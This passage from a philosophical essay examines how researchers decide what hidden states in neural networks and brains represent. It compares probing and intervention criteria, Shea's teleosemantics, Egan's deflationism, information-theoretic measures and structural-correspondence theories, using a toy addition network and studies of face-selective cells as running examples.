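To test for use, a researcher would like to remove the information about Z that the downstream part relies on, and nothing else. But nobody knows how the downstream part decodes Z, if it does. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins. She considers all the successful probes for Z that are plausible proxies for the downstream part, and suggests that these should be linear and no larger than they need to be. An intervention is a function *i* that changes the vector h(s). It meets the ablate condition if it makes every such probe g less certain about Z:

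H(g(i(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

Here H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. The intervention must also meet a control condition for every other property Y, which is that the probes for Y make nearly the same predictions as before:

KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(i(h(s)))) ≈ 0

An ablating intervention meets both conditions. The researcher applies it, runs the downstream part of the system on the altered vector and scores the output. If the system uses the information about Z on that input, the output should get worse "in an expected way".

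Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, ablating that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model switched to 99% "was" instead, its output might score worse, but this would not be evidence that it had used the subject's number. Harding would suspect that the intervention had disturbed some other property. On inputs where number makes no difference to the task, the criterion predicts no change.

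### The correct intervention

Suppose that BERT, after further training to judge grammar, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, Harding moves the vector so that every proxy's prediction gets closer to the true label distribution p, in which "waltzes" is certainly a noun:

KL(p ‖ g(i(h(s)))) < KL(p ‖ g(h(s)))

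The control condition applies as before. An intervention that meets both conditions is called a correct intervention. It is one kind of modify intervention, which pushes the proxies towards any label the researcher chooses. If the vector misrepresented the word, BERT should give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical after this intervention. A vector that lacked information about part of speech would contain no representation that could be wrong.

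Both definitions are idealised, since no researcher can train every plausible probe or control for every property. Harding recommends training several probes and treating the evidence as a matter of degree.

The control condition has a deeper problem, however, which appears at stage 1 of the two-stage addition network. Say the digits are 3 and 4, so the sum is 7 and the output is "no". These three interventions change the state in different ways:

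| New digits | What changes | What stays the same | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | First digit, sum, difference | Second digit | Changes to "yes" |
| 6 and 1 | Both digits, difference | Sum | Stays "no" |
| 5 and 6 | Both digits, sum | Difference | Changes to "yes" |

By this test, the network uses the first digit when the control is the second digit, but not when the control is the sum. The sum passes the test if the only control is the difference. Nobody can control for all the other variables at once, because any two of the four (the two digits, their sum and their difference) determine the other two.

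Harding accepts that researchers have to choose a finite list of controls, and that the list depends on which explanations they want to test. She adds that when two properties are correlated in the training data and no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the state represents. Her criteria therefore need to be supplemented with a theory of content.

### Shea's theory

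Harding motivates her criteria with the theory in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Shea begins with what he calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly under varied conditions and that some process has stabilised. The process can be natural selection, the organism's own survival or learning with feedback. Training a neural network is a fairly clear case of learning with feedback.

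He then defines the raw material for content. An item a in state F carries correlational information about b being in state G if

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb)

In the addition network, the sum is at least ten for 45% of the hundred pairs of digits and for 90% of the pairs whose first digit is 9. The first number at stage 1 therefore carries correlational information about the answer.

Information is exploitable only if the probability changes in the same direction throughout some region, and for a single underlying reason. Shea imagines a shade of green that marks harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, a toxin in leaves. Someone who gets sick from green meat and then avoids green leaves is right only by luck, because different facts explain the two correlations. Harding thinks a probe's success on new inputs is evidence of the kind of correlation Shea requires.

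Far too many exploitable correlations remain, and Shea narrows them down with a toy machine that moves along a line to a charging point. Component r correlates with the machine's position and component t with the charger's. A third component computes t − r, which correlates with the remaining distance, and a fourth sets the speed based on that distance.

Suppose that light falls on the workbench from one side and fades along it, so that component r also correlates with brightness. Position directly helps to explain how the machine reaches the charger, but brightness does so only if we add that it varies with position. On Shea's account, content is the correlational information that explains task performance directly, without relying on a further correlation. He means a causal explanation of how the behaviour succeeds and why it became stable. He thinks that this leaves less indeterminacy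 than asking which contents would make the best sense of the behaviour.

### Applying the rule to the addition network

We assume that training stabilised the network's task function, which is to answer correctly whether the sum of the digits a and b is at least ten. At stage 1, one number correlates perfectly with a and the other with b. These correlations explain why adding the two numbers gives the sum of the digits, and why comparing that sum with ten gives the right answer. The first number also correlates with the sum, but only because a is part of it.

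At stage 2, the single number correlates with the sum and, more weakly, with each digit. But a digit helps explain the right answer only through what it implies about the sum, so Shea's rule excludes the digits.

| Candidate content | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The digits | Content: one number stands for each | Excluded: they matter only through the sum |
| The difference | Excluded: it explains none of the successes | Excluded: it explains none of the successes |
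| The sum | Excluded: the correlation depends on the digits | Content, on the most natural reading |
| Whether the sum is at least ten | Excluded: the correlation depends on the digits | Disputed |

Shea's rule is stricter than the reading view, which allowed all four contents at stage 1. It also excludes the sum at that stage, which interventions on the output did not do.

But this exclusion assumes that the two numbers are separate vehicles. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea 2021) treats the representations in a deep network as patterns of activation across a whole layer, and stage 1 as a whole correlates perfectly with the sum. A defender can reply that if both stages represented only the sum, the step between them would do nothing. Shea wants contents to show how the internal processing is a method of performing the task, and the step from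 stage 1 to stage 2 makes sense as addition only if two digits go in. This seems right for the toy network, where the steps are known. In a trained network, people often use probes because they don't know the steps, so applying Shea's rule requires much of the explanation that probing was supposed to provide.

### Exploitability and mechanism

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four jointly sufficient conditions for a state to represent a feature z: the state carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

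Exploiting information here means adjusting behaviour to the state in a way that fits its content. Yetman can exploit a map of Toronto by navigating with it, but not by soaking up spilled milk with it. The map also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it doesn't represent ink supplies because nothing Yetman does with the map relates to them.

Exploitability is stricter than decodability, because a powerful probe might extract information that the network can't. For this reason, Yetman also prefers small linear probes. By that standard, the difference between the digits is exploitable at stage 1, but it doesn't meet the conditions about behaviour and mechanism, because nothing the network does depends on it.

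Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure, as correct representation explains success. Yetman disagrees, because whether a representation leads to success depends on how the system uses it. A person who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who never leaves the highways can get by with a map that shows only the highways correctly. Yetman therefore leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation.

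Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, treats representation as a concept that connects facts about wiring with facts about behaviour. An account of representation should let researchers start from a mechanism that produces behaviour and assign it a representational role and a content. It should also let them start from a role in a model of behaviour and look for the mechanism that fills it. Her position, representational pragmatism, requires that researchers can pick out the same state repeatedly with some probe, and that manipulating the state has the effects expected from its supposed role.

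The second requirement counts against gerrymandered contents. In the addition network, replacing the digits 3 and 4 with 5 and 2 changes their difference but not the output, so the difference plays no role. But the sum at stage 1 seems to meet both requirements. Pragmatists may accept this, since they allow different contents for different explanatory purposes, but then they don't offer a single content for every purpose.

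### Whether language models qualify

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes on its hidden states identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, which is evidence that the states carry information about the board.

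Goldstein and Levinstein then raise the objection that the states might contain only the history of moves, and that a probe that had learned the rules could compute the board from that history. This is the addition problem from stage 1. They answer it with interventions on the board state, which changed the model's moves as expected.

They also argue that models meet conditions about reasoning and structure. For reasoning, they cite a small network that learned to add numbers in modular arithmetic, where counting wraps round as on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, then later switched to a general method that placed the numbers on a circle and did the addition there.

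On teleosemantics, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection. It keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps traits that help an animal reproduce. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, because both processes set a standard for doing well or badly.

This is a good case that language models have representations of some kind, but not that those representations have any particular content. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open exactly what in the world the models represent, and Yetman also sets aside the question of how content is determined. A state could pass every test for being a representation while people still disagreed about whether it represented the board, the legal moves or something correlated with both.

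### What counts as the task

All these accounts except the purely informational one depend on what the network is supposed to be doing. For the addition network, this is a single yes-or-no question. But a modern language model first learns to predict text, then trains further on different objectives, and finally responds to a user's prompt, which may describe a task that wasn't in its training.

The BERT model in Harding's example was trained on more than one task. It first learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another, and was later trained, with a new classifier attached, to judge grammar. In her other example, GPT-3 decides whether "she" refers to the doctor or the patient without additional training. If content depends on a stabilised function, it is unclear what stabilised the function in this case. Harding doubts whether learning from a prompt should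 count, since the weights stay the same. She also points out that selection operates on whole models, because people stop using the less successful ones.

Harding's own solution is to stipulate the task, so that a state represents Z relative to D. This makes the tests usable, but it has the odd consequence that a state can gain a new content without any change in its activations. If someone attaches a second output to stage 2 of the addition network to show whether the sum is even, the state now represents evenness relative to the new task. Harding might accept this, since she wants to explain performance on a particular task.

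Yetman objects that content should explain behaviour across many tasks. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two places in the city. Yetman therefore ties content to all the robust behaviour related to a feature, but concedes that whether behaviour counts as robust can depend on which environment the explanation is about. For example, one study found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether they shared words, a shortcut that worked on common datasets but failed on one built to defeat it.

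A more promising reply is that tasks can be nested. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model trained to predict the next word of a physics textbook would benefit from tracking some physics. Training could select a state because its correlation with a physical quantity helps prediction, and a later prompt could draw on the same correlation. The state would then have a function before anyone writes the prompt. This reply doesn't cover a use that first appears in the prompt and never helped in training. For such a use, a defender of this view has to either let the researcher stipulate the task or accept that the state has no content.

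### The sum or only "at least ten"

Even a clear task may support a coarser content than researchers expect. Stage 2 of the addition network has nineteen possible values, but the output is the same for all values from 0 to 9 and the same for all values from 10 to 18. If a state represents what the network uses it for, stage 2 may represent only whether the sum is at least ten.

Harding's tests also somewhat favor "at least ten" over the exact sum. Suppose stage 2 contains 12 and an intervention moves it to 12.5. A probe for the exact sum then gives 12 and 13 about equal probability, so the intervention has ablated the sum, but the output is still correct. No intervention that preserves "at least ten" can change the output, so the sum fails the use test if "at least ten" is among the controls. The reverse test is impossible because holding the sum fixed also fixes whether it is at least ten.

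Correcting the state gives a similar result. If the digits are 4 and 8 and a fault sets stage 2 to 9, changing it to 12 repairs the output, so the state had misrepresented the sum. If the fault sets it to 14, changing it to 12 doesn't improve the output. By Harding's definition, 14 isn't a misrepresentation of the sum, though anyone who thinks stage 2 represents the sum will want to call it one.

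Shea has a better answer, because he holds that content depends on how a system produces a state as well as on how the system uses it. Values above 9.5 correlate with sums of at least ten because the value equals the sum. So the correlation with "at least ten" depends on the correlation with the sum, and the sum is the direct explanation. This reply is unavailable to teleosemantic theories that base content only on the consumer of a representation, because the exact sum matters to the output only by determining whether the sum is at least ten.

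Another reply is to look for more uses of the state. Column addition requires a digit to write down as well as a decision about carrying. If a second output computes the last digit of the sum from stage 2, the difference between 12 and 14 matters, and the network uses the finer content. Hidden states in language models usually feed many later computations, so the coarse reading may be less of a problem there than in the toy network. It still applies wherever a researcher has tested only one output.

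The remaining option is to accept some indeterminacy, as Shea does for his machine. He says that component t may represent the location of the charger or of something worth reaching, and that the system is too simple for the facts about it to determine which. But both descriptions apply to the same places throughout the machine's life. "The sum" divides the states of stage 2 into nineteen groups, while "at least ten" divides them into two, so one can accept Shea's kind of indeterminacy without accepting indeterminacy between these two contents.

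## The view that no single content is fixed, and the replies

Shea tolerates a little indeterminacy in simple systems. The philosopher Frances Egan goes much further. She argues that content plays no part in explaining how a system works, so scientists can assign whichever content suits their purposes. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument before trying to answer it:

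1. Content is explanatory if and only if it belongs to the "theory proper", the part of a scientific theory that is enough to explain the capacity under study.
2. Content belongs to the theory proper only if it is both essential and naturalistic. It is essential if scientists tell states apart partly by their contents, in such a way that a change of content would be a change in the system itself. It is naturalistic if some natural relation between the state and the world settles what the state is about, whatever anyone's purposes are.
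3. Content is neither. Scientists tell states apart by the mathematical functions they compute, and they choose contents partly for convenience.
4. So content is not part of the theory proper, and it explains nothing.

The example for the claim about functions comes from David Marr's theory of vision, in which certain cells compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian, an operation that sharpens gradual changes in brightness. The cells could go on computing this function in surroundings where scientists would assign them a different content, but if they stopped computing it, the organism would keep bumping into things.

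A brain area that responds to faces illustrates the claim about convenience. A researcher could say that its activity represents faces, face-like shapes, or two dots above a curved line, since the activity correlates with all three. She will probably say "faces", because her readers want to know how people recognise faces. Egan calls such a description a gloss. It connects the theory to what readers care about, and scientists could hardly do without it, but it adds nothing to the explanation.

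Egan accepts the correlations. Her theory proper includes the function, the mechanism that computes it, and an "ecological component", which consists of the reliable correlations between internal states and things in the surroundings. A scientist can therefore report that the area responds to all three things. But Egan rejects the further claim that one of them is what the area really represents.

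The two-stage addition network makes this view hard to dismiss. Suppose a bus company feeds it the numbers of passengers waiting at two stops, each from 0 to 9, to find out whether a minibus with nine seats is too small. Stage 1 now seems to represent passengers, but the network's weights and its activations for any pair of numbers are unchanged. On Egan's view, the earlier description of stage 1 as representing digits was already a gloss.

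Some descriptions may still be better than others. Egan counts the function the network computes as part of the theory, so she can reject "the difference between the digits" as a description as firmly as Shea does. But the function may not be unique either. Heemskerk notes that several mathematical functions can model the behaviour of the same neural structure. If someone takes each number x in the addition network to stand for 10ˣ, the step from stage 1 to stage 2 becomes multiplication, as on a slide rule, because 10ᵃ × 10ᵇ = 10ᵃ⁺ᵇ. An adder and a multiplier can therefore be physically identical, in which case the choice between the two descriptions looks a lot like a gloss too.

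### Labels chosen in advance

Researchers choose a probe's label before they train it. The labels "face", "face-like shape" and "two dots above a curved line" sort a collection of photographs in the same way unless the collection includes things like emoticons and the fronts of cars. Without such pictures, probes trained on the three labels would differ only in name.

A better collection of photographs can separate these three labels, but only because somebody thought of the alternatives. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a basic limit of probing. He wants to build a "thought logging" system, which would keep a running record of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes to propositions. Standard probes can't provide one. Each proposition needs its own probe, so a proposition that nobody has anticipated won't appear in the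 log. Researchers also need to know when the proposition is true to label the training examples. This is possible for a board game or a small artificial world where a key is or isn't in a chest, but it is much harder in realistic settings.

Chalmers describes a partial remedy by Feng and colleagues. One probe detects people's names, another detects countries, and a third matches names to countries. Together they can yield the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, so researchers don't have to train a separate probe for it. But they still have to decide that the probes should detect people, countries and the relation of living in a country.

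Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without preset labels, to rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Chalmers discusses one that researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. It had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. But the units then had to be named, in this case by Claude itself. The famous "Golden Gate Bridge" unit also responds to other bridges, so its name is open to the same question as "face". Decoders that write text have no fixed list of labels either, but they still describe a state in some words rather than others.

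Chalmers's limit concerns what probing can discover, not whether there is a single content to find, and he doesn't share Egan's conclusion. He accepts that an account of an AI system's algorithm might in principle predict everything the system does. But he thinks such an account could be too hard for people to follow, could miss generalisations, and wouldn't explain why the system acted as it did. Egan can agree that it would be hard to follow, since that is why she thinks scientists need a gloss. The generalisations are a bigger problem for her. Two networks could reach the same answers by different calculations, and the only thing they have in common might be that both keep track of whether it is raining.

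### What the brain itself can read

Heemskerk accepts Egan's conditions and argues that content sometimes meets them. The test case is *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, in which Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded 205 cells in two macaques, in brain regions that respond strongly to faces. They marked 58 landmarks by hand on each of 200 photographs, and the positions of the landmarks gave a face's shape. Warping each photograph so that its landmarks matched the average left what they called appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. They kept the 25 dimensions along which shape varied most and the 25 along which appearance varied most, so 50 numbers described a face. They then generated 2,000 faces from this space and showed the monkeys the whole set three to five times while recording each cell.

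A cell's firing rate r turned out to be roughly a weighted sum of the 50 features f:

r = w · f + c

Each cell therefore had a preferred direction w in the space of faces. If the equation is right, faces that differ only at right angles to w should all produce the same response, however different they look. Chang and Tsao made faces like this for individual cells while still recording from them. On average, the responses varied only 8.5% as much as they did along the preferred direction.

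They also decoded faces from all the cells together. They fitted a linear regression to the responses to 1,999 faces and used it to predict the features of the remaining one. With the predicted features, they could pick the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Heemskerk's argument depends on a difference between two of the regions. Cells in the middle region mostly responded to shape, and cells in the anterior region mostly responded to appearance. Both kinds of cell take the dot product of a face with a direction, so they compute the same function. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao tell them apart by content, which would make content essential in Egan's sense.

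Egan could answer that a dot product with one direction is a different function from a dot product with another. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle fixes the numbers in w, and that they depend on the external features the cell responds to. That is true, but Egan's theory already includes correlations with external features, so she can explain the numbers in w without calling those features content.

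So Heemskerk needs a stricter relation than correlation, and finds it in what the system can encode and decode. On the encoding side, a state can only represent something the system can detect. Philosophers have long asked why a state represents green rather than "grue", a made-up property that things have if they are green and seen before a certain date or blue and seen after it. Heemskerk borrows Karen Neander's answer that detecting grue would take a clock as well as detectors for green and blue. On the decoding side, a state can only represent what later stages can recover from it. If a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it feeds into respond the same way to both rates, a researcher with an electrode could read the colour but the rest of the brain could not. If content has to pass both tests, a change in content will always make a difference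 to something later in the system.

These constraints usefully exclude much of what a powerful probe could find, but they don't establish "face" as the content. Heemskerk concedes that the word is a gloss here, since Chang and Tsao never define it technically. The content is a precise arrangement of landmarks along specified dimensions. Most probes are labelled with everyday words, and for those Heemskerk's position is closer to Egan's than it first appears.

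Heemskerk also argues that content doesn't have to be unique, only determinate enough to be useful in an explanation, like anything else that scientists measure. Any ambiguity that remains is harmless if the competing descriptions pick out the same phenomena. This seems a fair standard for explaining one capacity, but it is less helpful for comparing probes, because two labels that explain one capacity equally well may not explain another equally well.

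The argument that a change in content must change the system is weaker. Heemskerk imagines that all faces become as flat as mannequins', that each face gives off its own sound, and that the cells and the later stages can somehow process sound. The monkey then either fails to recognise faces or recognises them by a new method, and in both cases the system has changed. But the example assumes that the cells have begun to process something new. When the bus company takes over the addition network, the content changes while the inside of the network stays the same. Heemskerk could say that the network now does a different job, but then the change is in its surroundings.

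Chang and Tsao's comparison of different sets of features gives Heemskerk better support. Their model explained an average of 57% of the variation in firing when it used shape and appearance, but about 30% when it used 50 dimensions extracted directly from the brightness of the images. If researchers chose their descriptions only to suit their readers, one choice shouldn't predict the cells' firing so much better than another.

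The idea that the brain decodes these features is still a hypothesis, as Heemskerk acknowledges. Chang and Tsao did the decoding themselves, from cells recorded one after another, whereas a brain would have to use cells firing at the same time. In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) also reject the claim that it "cracked the code" for recognising individual faces.

Newer recordings complicate the case. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and estimated each cell's preferred direction in successive 20-millisecond windows. Until about 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the cells used the same directions for faces as for other objects, a code suited to detecting faces. Then, for faces but not for other objects, the code changed across the population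 in less than 20 milliseconds. In the main dimensions, 62% of the cells in the middle region reversed their preferred direction for faces, and the cells became sensitive to finer features that help distinguish one face from another.

Chang and Tsao had averaged the responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so their single direction for each cell probably mixed the two codes. If the same firing rate represents one thing early on and another a moment later, later processing must somehow depend on which code is in use. The switch supports Heemskerk in one respect, because the cell keeps computing a weighted sum while what it encodes changes. It also makes "face" seem less like a gloss, at least for the early responses. The switch was robust for human and monkey faces but weaker for objects that merely look like faces, which is some evidence that the cells distinguish faces from face-like shapes.

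### The variable that shares the most information

Another reply is that a state represents whichever variable it shares the most information with. Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith have each defended theories of this kind. But no ranking by bits can place the sum above a more detailed variable. Stage 2 of the addition network, for example, shares 4.03 bits with the sum and 4.03 bits with the pair of digits.

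One can penalise the unnecessary detail by dividing the shared information by the joint entropy, which is the total uncertainty about the state S and the variable X together:

score = I(S;X) / H(S,X)

The score reaches 1 only when the state determines the variable and the variable determines the state. For stage 2 the results are:

| Candidate content | Information shared with stage 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
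| The sum | 4.03 bits | 1.00 |
| Both digits | 4.03 bits | 0.61 |
| Whether the sum is at least ten | 0.99 bits | 0.25 |
| The difference | 1.42 bits | 0.21 |
| One digit | 0.71 bits | 0.11 |

This result favors the proposal. The sum scores higher than "at least ten", which tests of use struggled to exclude, and the comparison doesn't require deciding what the network is for. The unscaled figures are less reassuring. The difference shares twice as much information with stage 2 as either digit does, although the network never subtracts. This is because a very low or very high sum forces the digits to be close together, and the sum and the difference are always both odd or both even.

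The serious trouble is that the sum has company at the top. Let g be any one-to-one relabelling, a function that never gives two values of X the same new label. Anyone can compute g(X) from X, so by the data-processing inequality g(X) can't share more information with the state than X does. Anyone can also recover X from g(X), so it can't share less:

I(S; g(X)) = I(S; X)

The joint entropy also stays the same, so the score doesn't change. Ten to the power of the sum scores 1, and so does 18 minus the sum. There are 19! (about 120 quadrillion) ways to rearrange the labels on nineteen values, and all of them get the same score.

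A defender can say that these are one content under many names, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperature. This reply works well enough at stage 2. At stage 1, however, the pair of digits and the pair made up of their sum and difference both score 1, since each pair determines the other. If the two pairs count as the same content, the theory gives no way to tell whether stage 1 represents the digits or their sum and difference, which is the sort of question it was supposed to answer.

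Usable information narrows the candidate contents a little. A linear probe can't accurately read ten to the power of the sum from stage 2, so a theory restricted to linear probes would exclude it, along with nearly all the scrambled labels. But the theory would still allow 18 minus the sum, which a linear probe reads perfectly, and it would give no reason to prefer either pair at stage 1.

A face affects a cell in the visual system only through the image on the retina, so the image shares at least as many bits with the cell's firing as the face does. Dividing the shared information by the joint entropy lowers the image's score because of its irrelevant detail. But the cells just before this one have already dropped much of that detail, so they are likely to score better than the face. A defender can get "face" as the answer only by restricting the candidates to things outside the body, and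 information alone doesn't justify that restriction.

### Matching a whole structure

States are easy to relabel when considered one at a time, but it is harder to find a new labelling that also matches the relations among them. At stage 2 of the addition network, the state for 12 lies between the states for 11 and 13, and most of the 120 quadrillion labellings would scramble that order.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines theories that ground content in structural correspondences. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with external things so that the relations among the states preserve the relations among the things. The two sets of relations can differ in kind. For example, distance between vectors could correspond to the time between events. Because the approach doesn't require direct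 contact with the things represented, it is attractive for language models that have encountered the world only through text.

Researchers have found correspondences of this kind. In BERT and two similar models, words for similar colours tended to have similar activations, though the match was modest but statistically significant. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, activity along certain directions ordered historical events by date.

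The objection is that the states' structure matches too many things. Any nineteen things in a row have the same order as the states of stage 2, including the first nineteen days of a month and the floors of a nineteen-storey building. More than one pairing can also work within a single domain, because reversing a row leaves each item with the same neighbours. Williams concludes that if structure alone were enough for representation, almost anything would be a representation, and its content would be radically indeterminate.

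Most defenders therefore add that the system has to exploit the correspondence, in a way that explains its success at some task. The standard example is place cells in rats, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other. According to several models of route planning, the brain can use these connections to find the shortest way to a goal before the rat sets off. The plan works to the extent that the connections match the layout of the place the rat is in. Some other place might have the same layout, but that would be irrelevant to the rat's success.

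Williams says that a correspondence may also be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else that explains the behaviour more directly. The colour results could be one such by-product. People presumably use "violet" and "purple" in similar sentences, and a model could predict text well by tracking how people use colour words. Its states would then also match the colours, but the colours themselves would not help explain its predictions.

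If a theory requires the system to exploit the match, the system's task must determine which of the matching domains is represented. The theory therefore needs an account of the task, as Shea's does. This is awkward for text-only models because their most obvious tasks are about text. Williams still takes seriously the possibility that these models represent things in the world.

### Measuring ambiguity

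How many interpretations a structure leaves open is partly an empirical question, and Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposes a way to measure it. The motivation comes from theories of consciousness. A computer can open the same string of bits as a picture or as a sound, but a brain state that is an experience of a red square can't equally well be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation R as the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation I:

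ambiguity = H(I|R)

It is zero if R leaves only one interpretation open.

The experiment used small networks that recognise handwritten digits and have ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out from the network's weights which digit each one stood for. The first method compares the incoming weights of every pair of neurons to produce a ten-by-ten table of similarities. It then tries all 3,628,800 orders of the neurons and picks the one whose table is closest to a reference table averaged from five networks with known labels. For a second method, Lässig trained a decoder on the tables from 800 networks. Some of the networks were trained with dropout and some without.

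| Networks | Correct digit, by matching | Correct digit, by trained decoder | Ambiguity that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with dropout | 100% | 75% | 0 bits |
| Trained without dropout | 38% | 25% | at most 2.92 of 3.32 bits |
| Untrained | 12% | 10% | at most 3.32 of 3.32 bits |

The relations among neurons can therefore be distinctive enough to identify every one of them. With only two neurons, the method did no better than chance, because similarity is the same in both directions and so can't distinguish them, as with the reversible row. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig added neurons, up to all ten.

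But the method requires knowing in advance that the network classifies digits, that there are ten options, and how other networks arrange them. Strictly speaking, Lässig measures H(I|R,C), where C is this context. Lässig thinks the limitation is practical rather than fundamental, partly because a decoder could identify from the weights, with 99.8% accuracy, whether a dropout network had learned digits or items of clothing. But Lässig had also supplied the two options in that test.

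The reference networks also bring back the problem of relabelling. If someone replaced "3" with "curve open to the left" throughout the reference labels, the method would return the new label with the same accuracy. The method shows that a neuron in one network corresponds to a neuron in another, but what they both represent has to be determined some other way. In this experiment, the people who labelled the digits determined it.

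Comparing the trained networks suggests that ambiguity in Lässig's sense differs from indeterminacy of content. The networks recognised digits about equally well with and without dropout, and the output neuron for 3 had the same function in both. It would be strange to say that this neuron clearly represents 3 in one network but hardly represents anything definite in the other. The training labels determine what an output neuron represents, even where its relations to the other neurons don't. Hidden units have no such labels, and Lässig didn't test them.

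## When several variables vary together

Some rival contents always vary together, such as a sum and 18 minus that sum, because each determines the other. Far more often, two variables could vary independently but happen to vary together in the data a researcher has collected. A probe trained to decode one of them may then be decoding the other, and the researcher can't detect the mistake from the probe's accuracy. This is probably the most common way to get the content of a state wrong, and better data can often fix it.

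Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use apples to illustrate the problem. Researchers show apples to a participant, who decides whether to eat each one, and look for the brain response that represents ripeness. If they use a variety that is usually red when ripe and green when unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness.

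Suppose half the apples in an orchard are ripe, 90% of the ripe ones are red, and 90% of the unripe ones are green. Suppose also that a neuron fires at one rate for red apples and another for green. A probe trained to predict ripeness from this neuron will be right 90% of the time, and it will pass the usual test on new apples from the same orchard. To show that the neuron tracks color rather than ripeness, researchers need to test the probe on ripe green apples.

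### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Pohl and colleagues turn this into a set of measures. They write s for the feature of interest, r for the response and n for any other features in the analysis:

Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about a feature that the response removes, which is roughly what a decoder's accuracy measures. Specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature explains. A response is invariant if other features make no difference to it once this feature is fixed. For example, some cells in the visual system respond to an object's category whichever way the object is turned.

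In the apple example, ripeness and colour each have one bit of entropy and share 0.53 bits. The neuron's sensitivity and specificity to ripeness are therefore both 0.53, which might look respectable for a noisy brain. But its invariance to colour is 0, because among ripe apples colour explains all the remaining variation in firing. A more direct check is to hold colour fixed:

Conditional sensitivity = I(s;r|n) / H(s|n)

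The neuron fires at the same rate for ripe and unripe apples of the same color, whether green or red, so its conditional sensitivity to ripeness is 0. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment on number in which the response passed this kind of test, because it still carried information about how many dots were in a picture when the experimenters held density, shape and surface area fixed.

If every ripe apple were red and every unripe one green, the formula would divide zero by zero. An undefined result seems right here, since such data contain no evidence either way.

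In the two-stage addition network, stage 2 shares 0.71 bits with the first digit, a, which has an entropy of 3.32 bits. Its sensitivity to a is therefore 0.71/3.32, or about 0.21. The other values follow in the same way:

| Variable | Stage 1: sensitivity | Stage 1: specificity | Stage 2: sensitivity | Stage 2: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both digits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| First digit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
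| Sum | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Whether the sum is at least ten | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Sensitivity alone doesn't distinguish the candidates at stage 1, where all five score 1. Adding specificity identifies the pair of digits at stage 1 and the sum at stage 2. The table also fits a pattern that Pohl and colleagues describe in the brain. Sensitivity can't increase from one stage to the next, by the data-processing inequality, while specificity to complex features tends to rise. Here the specificity to "at least ten" rises from 0.15 to 0.25, then to 1 at the output.

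The conditional measures are easier to misuse. When the second digit is held fixed, stage 2 determines the first digit exactly, so sensitivity to the first digit rises from 0.21 to 1. When the sum is held fixed instead, sensitivity drops to 0. A researcher who controlled for the second digit but not for the sum would conclude that stage 2 represents the first digit perfectly. Pohl and colleagues warn that all these measures can mislead when the analysis leaves out a relevant feature, and no formula can identify the missing feature.

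Their fourth dimension is functionality. A response is functional if later processes get their information about the feature from it. If activity spilled over from one brain area into a neighbour that has nothing to do with choosing food, the neighbour might carry information about ripeness without being functional. Pohl and colleagues hold that only causal evidence can establish whether a response is functional, and that direct interventions provide the best evidence. In one experiment on monkeys, stimulating neurons that preferred a particular direction of motion biased the animals' reports towards that direction.

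Functionality rules out correlations that play no role in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the neuron represents ripeness or colour. If the participant chooses apples by their colour, stimulating the colour neuron will change what they eat, just as it would if the neuron represented ripeness. On Shea's theory, the neuron might even represent ripeness, because the behaviour succeeds by getting ripe apples. Pohl and colleagues offer the four dimensions as a way to describe which kind of evidence a study has produced, and don't combine them into a verdict on content.

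### Uncertainty from any source

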